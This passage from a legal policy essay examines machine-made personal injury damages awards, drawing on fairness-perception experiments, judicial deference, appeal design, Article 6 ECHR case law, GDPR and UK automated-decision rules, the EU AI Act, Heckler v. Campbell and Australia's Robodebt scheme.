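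Vos and Clément relied on experience and economic reasoning, and neither offered a measurement. The rate at which reviewers change decisions does not settle the matter. According to Insurance Journal, California's reviewers overturned only 10.2% of the treatment refusals they examined in 2025, which could mean that about nine in ten refusals were correct or that the reviewers trusted them too readily.

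A court could measure deference directly by giving two groups of judges the same file with different machine figures:

deference = difference between the groups' average awards / difference between the machine's figures

If one group of judges sees a machine figure of £12,000, the other sees £18,000, and their average awards differ by £3,600, deference is 0.6 (£3,600 divided by £6,000). An appeal would then correct only 40% of the machine's error. A claimant whom the machine had underpaid by £6,000 would recover only £2,400 of it, even though the judge thought she had considered the case independently.

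The simplest protection is to hide the automated figure from the judge. Section 51 of the Irish statute keeps the board's assessment out of evidence if the claim goes to court. American federal courts must keep an arbitrator's award from the trial judge until the case is over. A similar rule for automated awards would have to stop the parties from mentioning the figure, since both would know it and one would usually want to rely on it.

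Hiding the machine's figure from the judge suits a rehearing but not a review for error, because she cannot look for mistakes in an award she has not seen. She could write down her own figure first, then open the machine's award and explain any large difference. That order would keep her valuation independent and still let her notice a fact she had missed. She would also need enough time to value the claim properly and regular practice at doing so. Lord Sales worries that judges who rely on machines will lack that practice.

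A second model is a poor substitute for a human judge. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would just repeat the original decision. Language models tend to agree with one another, which suggests that it often would.

### People who do not appeal

A right of appeal does not help an underpaid claimant who never uses it. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, most of whom were on platforms that allowed appeals against content removal. Of these users, 230 appealed and 245 did not. Some of those who did not appeal said they did not know how, and others expected no reply. A deleted post matters less than compensation for a broken leg, but an injured person who has no lawyer and is offered a sum without explanation could easily give up for the same reasons.

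Poverty can prevent even a promising appeal. Suppose the motorcyclist has a 60% chance of winning the £4,000 in dispute and a 40% chance of losing £4,000 under a loser-pays rule. Appealing would gain the motorcyclist £800 on average. An insurer with hundreds of similar disputes would appeal every time, but a claimant with no savings could not risk the loss.

In Queensland, people who represent themselves bring nearly half of all appeals, although that figure does not show how many underpaid people never appealed. An easy first step probably helps people appeal without a lawyer. In Ireland, a claimant can refuse an assessment just by telling the board in writing.

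The notice of an award should set out the facts and comparisons behind the figure and explain clearly how to appeal. *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021), an article in the University of Melbourne's online magazine *Pursuit*, suggests letting people check and correct the information before the system decides. A claimant whose recovery was recorded as seven months instead of nine could then correct it without appealing. Waiving fees and protecting claimants from having to pay the insurer's legal costs would help those who still disagree, but would also increase the number of hearings.

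Some claimants need a review that they do not have to request. In Ireland, a court must approve the assessment of a child's claim before anyone can accept it. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that a judge allowed Ella Dunne, who was 15 when she was in a road accident, to reject an assessment of €21,000 after hearing that it did not reflect the full value of her claim. An automated scheme could extend this protection to adults with serious injuries and no lawyer.

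Even a generous right of appeal can leave an error uncorrected if it affects many people slightly. Suppose the machine undervalues back injuries by £300 in 5,000 claims. Together the claimants lose £1.5 million, but hardly any of them would appeal over £300, and a judge who saw one of the awards could not distinguish the shortfall from ordinary noise. Lyons and colleagues recommend audits to find such errors. If judges revalued a random sample of 625 of these awards without seeing the machine's figures, averaging would reduce the noise from £2,500 per valuation to £100, small enough to reveal the £300 shortfall. At two hours per file, the audit would take 1,250 hours. A court with the power to reopen closed awards could then order insurers to pay the difference to all 5,000 claimants, including those who had never complained.

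## How appeal and human review affect public acceptance

The right to appeal might make people more willing to accept a machine's decisions, as Vos predicts, even if appeals correct few awards. Researchers have mostly tested ideas like this by describing an invented decision to people online and asking how fair it seems. Their results give his prediction some support and also suggest that human involvement can reassure people even when it does very little.

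### The human-AI fairness gap

People tend to rate a procedure as less fair when a machine decides instead of a human, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) measured this gap in two experiments with American participants, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Each participant read one story about a man called John Smith and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair.

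In the first experiment, 1,710 people read one of three stories, in which John wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. He lost in all three. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

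On average, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than the human judge's. In the second experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. That is about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings, so opinions of the two procedures overlapped considerably. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 59% chance that someone who read about the human judge gave a higher rating than someone who read about the algorithm.

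The camera story is the closest to a damages claim, since it is a civil dispute about money. The gap between the human's score and the algorithm's was 0.35 points, compared with 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but the differences between these gaps could be due to chance. The refund procedure scored surprisingly low whoever decided, at 3.59 with a human and 3.24 with an algorithm, while a human scored 4.63 on bail and 4.97 on sentencing. Perhaps readers disliked the seller's terms, which forced John into arbitration. If so, a compensation scheme that claimants had chosen might score higher than one imposed on them.

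### Hearings and decisions people can follow

When John had a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. When the decision was easy to follow, it came from a flowchart, and anyone could check how much each factor had counted. In the second experiment, a hearing raised the average fairness rating by 0.29 points, and a decision that was easy to follow raised it by 0.30. Together these increases almost exactly equal the gap between the human and the algorithm, and Chen and colleagues found that people rated an algorithm with both features as no less fair than a human with neither.

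But the same features helped human judges at least as much. These are the average ratings in the second experiment, calculated from the published regressions:

| | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

If anything, the gap was slightly wider when both decision-makers offered a hearing, though again this could be chance. A machine can therefore match a human only where the human procedure lacks something the machine provides. It might match an Irish assessor, who decides from documents without a hearing. An English judge who hears the motorcyclist and explains her award is harder to match. A published tariff could still have one advantage over her, because people can redo its arithmetic but can't fully retrace how she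 arrived at £18,000.

Participants also said how accurate they thought the decision-maker was, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to put his case. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and the chance to put his case for only 2%. The researchers acknowledge that these percentages assume nothing unmeasured affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. This is a strong assumption, because a general dislike of computers could easily have affected both.

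If the percentages are roughly right, showing that a machine is accurate would increase trust in it more than making it seem sympathetic. Accuracy is harder to show for damages than for many other decisions. A court can check whether a defendant released on bail returned for trial, but it has no known correct sum for a broken leg to compare an award with.

### When a human barely looks

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The third arrangement, human sign-off, was not part of Chen and Tobia's previous project, and it eliminated the fairness gap.

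The thoroughness of the human review made surprisingly little difference. Hermstrüwer (2026) explains in *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the summary of a talk given before publication, that the human carried out either a thorough review or a brief one, and that the brief review was enough to close the fairness gap.

A judge's sign-off removed the whole gap among White and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals. One possible reason is that a judge reassures only people who trust judges, although the experiments do not establish this. A court that surveyed its users would need to report the results by group, because the average could be good even if the human reviewer had not reassured some claimants.

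Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose the machine undervalues back injuries by £300, and a judge spends five minutes reviewing each of its 10,000 draft awards. The reviews would take 833 hours, a ninth of the 7,500 hours that the 1,500 trials take now. The judge would have almost no chance of noticing a £300 shortfall in five minutes. Yet if the experiments carry over to damages, the public would consider the scheme as fair as a court.

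A more careful review would find more mistakes but would not increase trust, so a government that judged the scheme by satisfaction surveys would have no reason to pay for it. This is a strong argument for measuring errors separately, with random audits.

The reassurance may not last. Participants read an abstract description of a brief review, and might have felt differently after a news report that a judge had approved a hundred awards in a day. The result also doesn't show that an appeal would work as well as sign-off, because under sign-off a human decides every case, whereas under Vos's proposal most claimants would receive an award that no human had looked at.

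### An appeal after a bad result

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested appeals directly, though for decisions by companies rather than courts. They ran nine surveys with 4,227 respondents in total, all in the United States and recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The computer programs in their scenarios chose songs, advertisements, videos to remove, job applicants and insurance claims to pay. After each scenario, respondents used a slider with a hidden scale from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

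Two of the surveys show most clearly when an appeal helps. Both told respondents whether the result was good or bad for the person concerned and which safeguard the company had in place. In one of them, the scenarios also revealed a factor that had partly determined the decision. This was the person's online activity, the day of the week or the person's race, so about two-thirds of those decisions rested partly on something arbitrary or discriminatory. The table gives the change in the rating compared with simply telling people that a computer had made the decision:

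| Safeguard | No factor revealed | Factor revealed, often arbitrary or racial |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +8.3 | +1.7 |
| Annual independent audit | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Professional hired to oversee the system | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Assessment of the system's impact | −4.6 | −2.0 |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the other survey, an appeal was the most effective safeguard, but it raised the rating by only 8.3 points on a 200-point scale, while a bad result lowered it by 27.4. The figure for appeals averages over good and bad results, and Martin and Waldman report that an appeal can add legitimacy when the result is bad, which is the case that matters most for an underpaid claimant.

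Race lowered the rating by 39.6 points and the day of the week lowered it by 22.9, and a right of appeal did almost nothing to offset these drops. Something similar could happen in a damages claim. If a young woman learned that a machine had reduced her award for lost earnings because women are paid less, being able to appeal would probably not make her feel much better.

An appeal did not make a discriminatory decision acceptable to respondents, but they knew about the discrimination only because the scenario revealed it. A claimant who received only a figure and an appeal form would be in the same position as the respondents who were shown no factor, and the appeal did make the decision seem more legitimate to those respondents. A right of appeal could therefore help to conceal a bad input unless the notice of the award also disclosed the machine's inputs.

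### Three safeguards for a rejected loan

An appeal, an explanation and a human overseer often come together, so it is hard to tell which of them people value. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) separated them in an experiment with 267 participants. Each participant read about a rejected application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday.

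The researchers varied whether Kim received an explanation and whether a bank employee oversaw the system. They also gave Kim one of three options: no way to contest the decision, a chance to object and supply new information to the same system, or a rehearing, in which a different human made a completely new decision.

The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and an explanation improved people's view of the information Kim had received. People who rated either kind of fairness higher also tended to rate the whole process higher. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight helped, but their study could have missed a small benefit. Each of the 24 combinations of story and safeguards had only about 11 people, although every comparison pooled many of these groups.

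It also seems to contradict the finding that a brief human review can close the fairness gap, but the humans in the two studies had different roles. The bank employee looked only at applications for which the algorithm's result was uncertain, so Kim could not count on a human seeing the file. In the court experiments, a human made the final decision in every case. The professional overseer in Martin and Waldman's scenarios made no difference either. People seem to care much more about whether a human decides their case than about whether one supervises the machine.

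Two of the more exploratory results are reasons to doubt that an appeal will satisfy claimants. Participants could still give low ratings to Kim's chance to be heard and influence over the result when an appeal was available. Human oversight may also have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. An appeal to a judge could have the same drawback, since two claimants with the same injury and the same automated award might receive different sums on appeal.

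In a preliminary study, researchers asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a loan refusal. Of these, 28 named the factors behind the decision or the weight given to each, while only 10 objected to the use of AI. The most popular explanation, chosen by 43%, showed both the effect of each factor and the changes that would have reversed the result. For the motorcyclist, a similar notice would show how much of the £18,000 came from his nine months of recovery and how much more he would have received for eleven. He could then see whether a disagreement with the doctor was worth pursuing.

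### Is an appeal worth more when the machine errs more?

The obvious reason to want an appeal is that machines make mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether this is the only reason. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. In this conjoint experiment, the features of each system varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

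| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
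| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

People chose systems that offered a re-review, the equivalent of an appeal, roughly 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time. The re-review mattered a little over half as much as having a human decision-maker, and slightly more than the option to avoid the machine altogether. This suggests that claimants seeking damages would value a right of appeal even if they had already been free to choose a judge.

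Wang and colleagues tested whether people valued the appeal only for correcting mistakes by looking at how its effect changed with the error rate. The effect barely changed, and the results ruled out a change of more than three percentage points in either direction. If people valued the appeal only for correcting mistakes, it should have been worth considerably more at higher error rates. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, a system with a 10% error rate wrongly rejects 100 and one with a 30% rate rejects 300, so an appeal has three times as many mistakes to correct in the second system.

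The value of a human decision-maker did not rise with the error rate. It was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. Applicants disliked errors, since a cut in the error rate mattered as much as putting a human in charge, but they did not treat the appeal mainly as a way to fix them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations. The description did not say how often appeals succeeded, and applicants may have assumed that a company with an error-prone machine would also handle appeals carelessly. Alternatively, they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the machine was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested.

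The appeal in the experiment also cost nothing and caused no delay. Claimants would probably find an appeal much less attractive if they had to risk £4,000 in legal costs. A job applicant who distrusts one employer can also try another, while the motorcyclist has one claim and usually one court, so he may care more about an appeal than the applicant does.

### Why an appeal might reassure people

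Besides correcting errors, human review may attract people because it gives them voice, the chance to put their side to somebody who has to listen. Wang and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people judged a procedure fairer after having their say, even when it came too late to change the decision. The benefit of a hearing in the John Smith experiments fits this explanation. The 2% share for voice does not contradict it, because that figure concerns the difference between humans and algorithms, and people can value a hearing without believing that a human listens better.

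An appeal decided on paper, without a hearing, would give claimants less voice than the oral rehearing many of them probably imagine, but it might be much faster. In a 2022 study by Lyons and three co-authors, which Wang and colleagues cite, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. This is somewhat at odds with the job seekers' strong preference for a human. Perhaps people want a human to make the initial decision but, once rejected, mainly want a quick and thorough review.

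A right of appeal may also make automated assessment more acceptable by giving claimants some control over the outcome. According to research cited in the hiring study, people are far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answer, even when the permitted adjustment is too small to improve the result much. But the low ratings for Kim's influence over the result suggest that people notice when they have little control.

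A right of appeal can reassure people who never use it. Someone may accept an award because a judge is available to review it, just as participants accepted a court decision that a human had only briefly reviewed. The hiring results fit this explanation well, since the value of an appeal stayed the same whether there were many errors to correct or few. But the results would also fit if people believed that a right of appeal shows respect for the applicant, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

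The design of an appeal depends on whether claimants want errors corrected or only want reassurance. If they want errors corrected, they should prefer a full rehearing to a review for error, and should lose faith in an appeal that rarely changes anything. If reassurance is enough, a government could offer a narrow, expensive appeal that few people use and still win acceptance. The second possibility is currently better supported. It is also more troubling, because public approval would then be very weak evidence that the appeal worked.

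Experience could change this, because people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, as another study cited by Wang and colleagues found. Every successful appeal is public evidence of a mistake. A well-used appeal system could therefore reduce public acceptance of the algorithm, at least for a time, even while making awards more accurate.

Not every study finds that appeals help. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and others in which none of several appeal designs made people think an algorithmic decision was fairer. The evidence suggests that the right to contest a decision usually helps somewhat, and that the size of the benefit depends on details researchers have only begun to compare.

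### Winners, losers and kinds of dispute

People judge a decision partly by whether they like the result. When Martin and Waldman's respondents knew only the decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered the legitimacy rating by 43.9 points. For unimportant decisions, such as the choice of songs, the average rating was +50.2 after a good result and −9.3 after a bad one. These results were for an imaginary stranger, and someone who had lost their own money might react more strongly.

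John Smith and Kim lost in every story. Losers have the most reason to question a procedure, so the stories are a demanding test, but they do not show how far a good result would narrow the fairness gap. A damages award is rarely a clear win or loss. The motorcyclist may receive £18,000 after hoping for £22,000, while the insurer, which had offered £14,000, thinks it has lost as well. Whether he sees the award as a success may depend more on what his solicitor told him to expect than on who set the figure.

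The evidence is mixed on whether the seriousness of a decision affects how people judge it. Respondents in the company surveys rated decisions about hiring and insurance as much less legitimate than decisions about songs and advertisements, with a gap of 47.2 points in the simplest survey. But whether Kim wanted the loan for a house or a holiday had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the process was, and the fairness gap did not clearly differ between a camera refund and a prison sentence.

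Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers asked. Each person in the company surveys rated 20 to 30 scenarios in a row, which invited comparisons between decisions about a playlist and decisions about a job, while the other participants saw a single case. In the insurance scenarios, the program decided which claims to pay by predicting how likely the policyholder was to fight a denial. Many people would call that illegitimate however small the claim, so the low ratings may reflect the program's method as much as the importance of the decision.

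In a damages scheme, a model trained on settlements could learn to offer less to people who tend to give up. It would then be applying an objectionable rule that nobody had written down.

### From invented cases to real claimants

None of these experiments tested how people judge damages set by a machine, with or without an appeal. The closest is the $2,500 camera refund, which could only be granted in full or denied, and the researchers did not vary the right of appeal. That experiment is weak evidence of how people would react to a machine valuing a broken leg, since they may accept that a machine can detect a smudge on a lens but still resent it for deciding how much money their pain is worth.

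Nearly all the participants in these experiments were observers. The job seekers imagined being assessed, but they chose between hypothetical systems. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that people subject to a decision react differently from people watching it. None of the participants had been hurt, waited two years for an award or needed the money for rent. A claimant in that position might overlook many flaws in the process in return for a quick award, or might be angrier than any survey respondent. The experiments also leave out the insurer, which pays the award and has the same right to reject or appeal it.

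Acceptance can also mean either using a system or considering it fair. The job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 150 of them, or 7.8%, doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. Vos's example of the millions of disputes that eBay settles without human intervention therefore shows that people will use such a system, but it is weaker evidence that they consider it fair. In Ireland, where about half of all assessments by humans are refused, some claimants may refuse a figure they consider fair because they expect to negotiate a better one.

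A simple experiment could test Vos's prediction directly. Researchers would give people with recent minor injuries a valuation of their own injury and say that it came from a judge, a machine, a machine with a review for error, or a machine with a full rehearing. They would also vary the sum, giving some people a generous figure and others a low one, and ask whether the procedure was fair and whether they would accept the money.

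If an appeal had the same effect as a hearing did in the John Smith experiments, and opinions varied as much, the researchers would need about 585 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The most informative comparison would be among people given low figures. If the offer of a rehearing made them more willing to accept an award that was £4,000 too small, the appeal would have succeeded in Vos's sense, but those who accepted because of it would have lost £4,000.

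## Who answers for a machine-made award

If a claimant accepts £4,000 too little because a right of appeal has reassured him, he will never use that right, so somebody else has to be responsible for finding the mistake. The person responsible for a mistake rarely has to pay for it. For example, nobody can sue an English judge over a wrong decision, but she answers for it by giving reasons, which a higher court can examine before changing the result.

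Like a judge's award, a machine-made award needs reasons and somebody with the power to change it. But a program repeats its mistake in every similar claim, while a judge's mistake usually affects one claimant. Accountability for machine-made awards therefore also requires a person responsible for the rule or the model, and a way to find errors that affect many people.

A rule-based program can explain an award by printing the calculation. Explanations from a learned system are less reliable. Vos (2025) said in his Durham speech that people will be able to track the results of machine-made decisions but will find the process increasingly hard to check. He added that machines in some experiments had produced equally compelling reasons for opposite conclusions. If a model can produce equally fluent reasons for awarding £14,000 or £22,000, its reasons for awarding £18,000 are no evidence that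 the figure is right. A list of the facts and past awards it used is more helpful, because the claimant can check them.

### How an appeal can make up for a flawed first decision

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing of a civil dispute by an "independent and impartial tribunal". A body that falls short of this standard can still make the first decision if a proper court with "full jurisdiction" can correct it afterwards. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights took this principle from *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about doctors disciplined by their own profession. According to the European Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), full jurisdiction means in principle that the reviewing court can examine every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute.

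In practice the Strasbourg court sometimes accepts less. John Bryan put up two brick buildings on farmland in Cheshire. He said they were for agriculture, but the council thought they looked like houses and ordered him to demolish them. A planning inspector largely upheld the order, and the High Court could overturn the inspector's decision only for an error of law, such as an irrational finding. The inspector did not count as independent, because a minister could take a case away from him at any time. Bryan still lost in Strasbourg, because planning is a specialised field, the inspector had followed a fair procedure with many of a court's safeguards, and Bryan had stopped disputing the facts by the time of the High Court hearing.

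The result was different for Tiga Tsfayo, who had come to London from Ethiopia and spoke poor English. She missed the deadline to renew her housing benefit, lost £860 and asked the council to backdate her claim. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), three councillors from the same council rejected her appeal. They decided she must have received letters about the council tax she owed, although nobody produced any. Central government normally refunded 95% of housing benefit but only 50% of backdated payments like hers, so the council would have lost money if she had won. The court found a violation. The Landmark Chambers barristers' summary, *Tsfayo v United Kingdom*, explains that the councillors' link to the council might have affected their findings of fact in a way judicial review could not correct.

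A full rehearing of a machine's award would probably pass this test, since the judge would decide the facts and the sum for herself. But Lord Hoffmann, in an English housing case quoted in the Tsfayo judgment, set a stricter standard for disputes over private rights. He thought judges should decide them even if administrators would be cheaper, and that an appeal could not make up for the first decision-maker's lack of independence. The motorcyclist's claim against the van driver is such a dispute. Under the court's guide, which is more permissive, efficiency can justify a first decision even by a judicial body that does not fully comply with Article 6.

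A government could avoid much of this uncertainty by copying Ireland, where the assessors' figure binds the parties only if both accept it. Nobody imposes a decision on them, and if either refuses the figure, the case goes to an ordinary court.

Review for error is riskier. Suppose the machine uses the earlier formula for a broken leg, which adds £5,000 if pain persists. It finds that the motorcyclist took nine months to recover, but gives more weight to a doctor who thinks his pain has gone, and awards £13,000 instead of £18,000. If the reviewing judge can overturn the finding about pain only when it is irrational, she has to let it stand, because a doctor's report supports it. The motorcyclist would have a complaint much like Tsfayo's.

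He might still lose it. In *Tomlinson and others (FC) v Birmingham City Council*, a homelessness case, the county court had to accept a council officer's view of who was telling the truth. One claimant, Fazia Ali, took her case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2015, even though she disputed a simple fact. The European court gave weight to the council's role in running a welfare scheme with limited funds. That reasoning is hard to apply to a motorcyclist suing a driver.

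If he accepts the facts and argues only that the formula's £1,000 for each month of recovery is too low, his case is closer to Bryan's. The government could argue that valuing pain is a specialised task like planning, but planning decisions involve public policy, and judges have always valued pain themselves. A safer rule would let the reviewing judge hear evidence and correct any disputed fact, and have her defer only on the choice of figure.

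The guide requires a reviewing court that finds an error to be able to cancel the decision and either make a new one or send the case back. Sending it back to the same fixed program would be pointless unless somebody had changed the inputs or the rule. The appeal must also be affordable, because the guide lists prohibitive costs among the barriers that can breach Article 6. Where court fees rise with the sum in dispute, the state must be able to waive or reduce them.

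### Could the machine itself be a tribunal?

If a machine counted as an independent and impartial tribunal, Article 6 would not require an appeal from its decisions, since the article does not oblige states to set up appeal courts. The argument for counting it as one starts from a tribunal's function, which is to give binding decisions by applying rules of law after a set procedure. A tribunal does not have to be an ordinary court, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted a Swedish board that compensated victims of crime. A program also has no career interests or personal ties to the litigants. In his 2024 lecture, Vos said it might one day be possible to demonstrate that AI decisions are fair and impartial.

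However, the court held in a 2020 case about an Icelandic judge's appointment that a tribunal consists of judges chosen on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. A government could test a program's competence, but it is hard to see how it would test the program's integrity. Vos argues that a machine cannot be independent because its training dictates its response, though he concedes that upbringing shapes people too. He also points out that machines cannot feel mercy or sympathy. That matters less for damages than for sentencing, because an English judge is supposed to compensate the motorcyclist for his leg regardless of how sorry she feels for him. In Durham, Vos thought that an AI was probably not a tribunal, but he could see both sides.

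A more practical objection concerns who controls the program. In Bryan's case, the minister's power to remove the inspector was enough to undermine the inspector's independence, even though ministers rarely used it. A minister who could alter a model while claims were pending would cause the same problem. If the insurance industry body behind the whiplash portal also ran a program that decided disputed awards, its position would be uncomfortably similar to that of the councillors in Tsfayo's case. A ministry might be acceptable as the operator for road accident claims, but less so when the health service is the defendant.

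Vos also worries that, if a machine cannot be a tribunal, every judgment informed by machine learning might breach Article 6. That worry goes too far, because a judge can still reject a machine's suggestion. The danger arises when she treats it as binding. France lost *Chevrol v. France* in 2003 after its highest administrative court had followed a minister's opinion instead of deciding the point itself.

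People can give up the right to a tribunal, as they do when they freely choose arbitration. In Edinburgh, Vos insisted that any such consent be "fully informed". A claimant who cannot pay his rent does not consent very freely if he must choose between a machine's decision today and a judge's in two years.

### Laws on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, as a damages award clearly does. The exceptions cover explicit consent, certain contracts, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A decision that uses health data, as almost every injury award must, also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

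The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan, argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Vos reads the judgment as a sign that Article 22 may actually prohibit automated decisions, but not human decisions made with a machine's help. That distinction may not hold if a judge signs off on the machine's figure almost every time, because a claimant could use the reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that the machine made the decision.

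The United Kingdom has since replaced its own version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and permits many such decisions with safeguards. But Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that the relaxation does not apply to special category data, which includes health information. An automated injury award would therefore still need explicit consent or a law that authorises it in the public interest.

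The organisation making the decision must tell the claimant about it, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. A well-designed appeal could meet most of these requirements. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they decided that a five-minute check was enough, a scheme with such a check would escape the restrictions on solely automated decisions. The scheme might also satisfy the public, since even a brief human review reassures people.

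Data-protection law is a poor fit for a dispute between two sides because it protects only living people. If the machine awarded £10,000 too much, an insurer would have to rely on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also protects companies. Data-protection regulators cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so an appeal judge might have to enforce the claimant's data-protection rights.

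The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Taken literally, this wording covers a system that helps a judge but not one that replaces her, though Vos thinks such a gap would be surprising. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must make effective human oversight possible. CEPEJ adds that those who use them must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. In June 2026 it reported that the main duties would begin in December 2027 instead of mid-2026, and the amendment postponing them took effect in July.

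The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output. Its preamble excludes programs that simply carry out rules written by people, so a calculator that looked up nine months of whiplash in a table would probably fall outside it. The privacy laws have no such limit:

| Law | In force | Applies to a rule-based calculator? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Already | Yes, whatever the method |
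| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Since 2018 | Yes, if no human is really involved |
| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | Since 5 February 2026 | Yes, if there is no meaningful human involvement |
| AI Act, main high-risk duties (EU) | From December 2027 | Probably not, if people wrote every rule |

The privacy laws leave it unclear whether a tariff award has meaningful human involvement if a doctor decides that the injury will last nine months and the program only looks up the sum. The doctor has made the most important decision, and an insurer could argue that this is enough. The claimant could reply that the doctor never considered what the award should be, and that nobody could have changed it. That reply seems stronger where the law leaves some choice about the sum than where Parliament has fixed it.

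### A fixed table with a way out

The US Supreme Court considered a similar division of work in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, had applied for disability benefits. Officials used to ask vocational experts in each case whether someone like her could find other work, and critics complained that similar claimants received different answers. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a grid. An official established the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, then looked up the result in the grid.

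Campbell was 52, had limited education and, according to the judge who heard her claim, could still do light work. The grid therefore classed her as not disabled. A lower court said the government had to name specific jobs she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the number of suitable jobs in the national economy was a general question, which the government could settle once, by regulation, rather than at every hearing. Claimants could still present evidence about their own abilities and show that the grid did not fit them.

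This is a good model for a tariff. A minister would be responsible for the table, and a claimant could dispute the facts or argue that the case fell outside it. But the grid did not make the facts easier to establish. If the judge had decided that Campbell could do only sedentary work, she would have counted as disabled under a different row. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented in part, thought the hearing had not properly examined her capacity for light work.

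The comparison has limits. The number of jobs in the economy is a fact that economists can estimate, while a table of damages also contains a judgement about what pain is worth. Another private party pays the damages, whereas the benefits came from the state. A learned system also lacks the grid's main advantage, a table of rules that the public can read and criticise before it takes effect.

Lord Hoffmann illustrated the division of responsibility with tax, where Parliament decides the rates and an independent tribunal applies them to each taxpayer. The whiplash tariff fits that arrangement, because ministers answer to Parliament for the sums and have no say in individual claims. When a language model produces the £18,000 award, nobody has chosen the sum, so the law would need to name the person who chose the training data and the tests and allowed the courts to use the model.

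### Robodebt and the appeals that changed nothing

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Recipients' benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The system took each recipient's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year and compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

Suppose a woman earned nothing for six months while on benefits, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gave A$1,000 for each, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She then had to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing. The arithmetic was simple and consistent, but the law required the assessment to use her actual earnings in each fortnight.

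Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But the government kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. The court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, affecting some 433,000 people.

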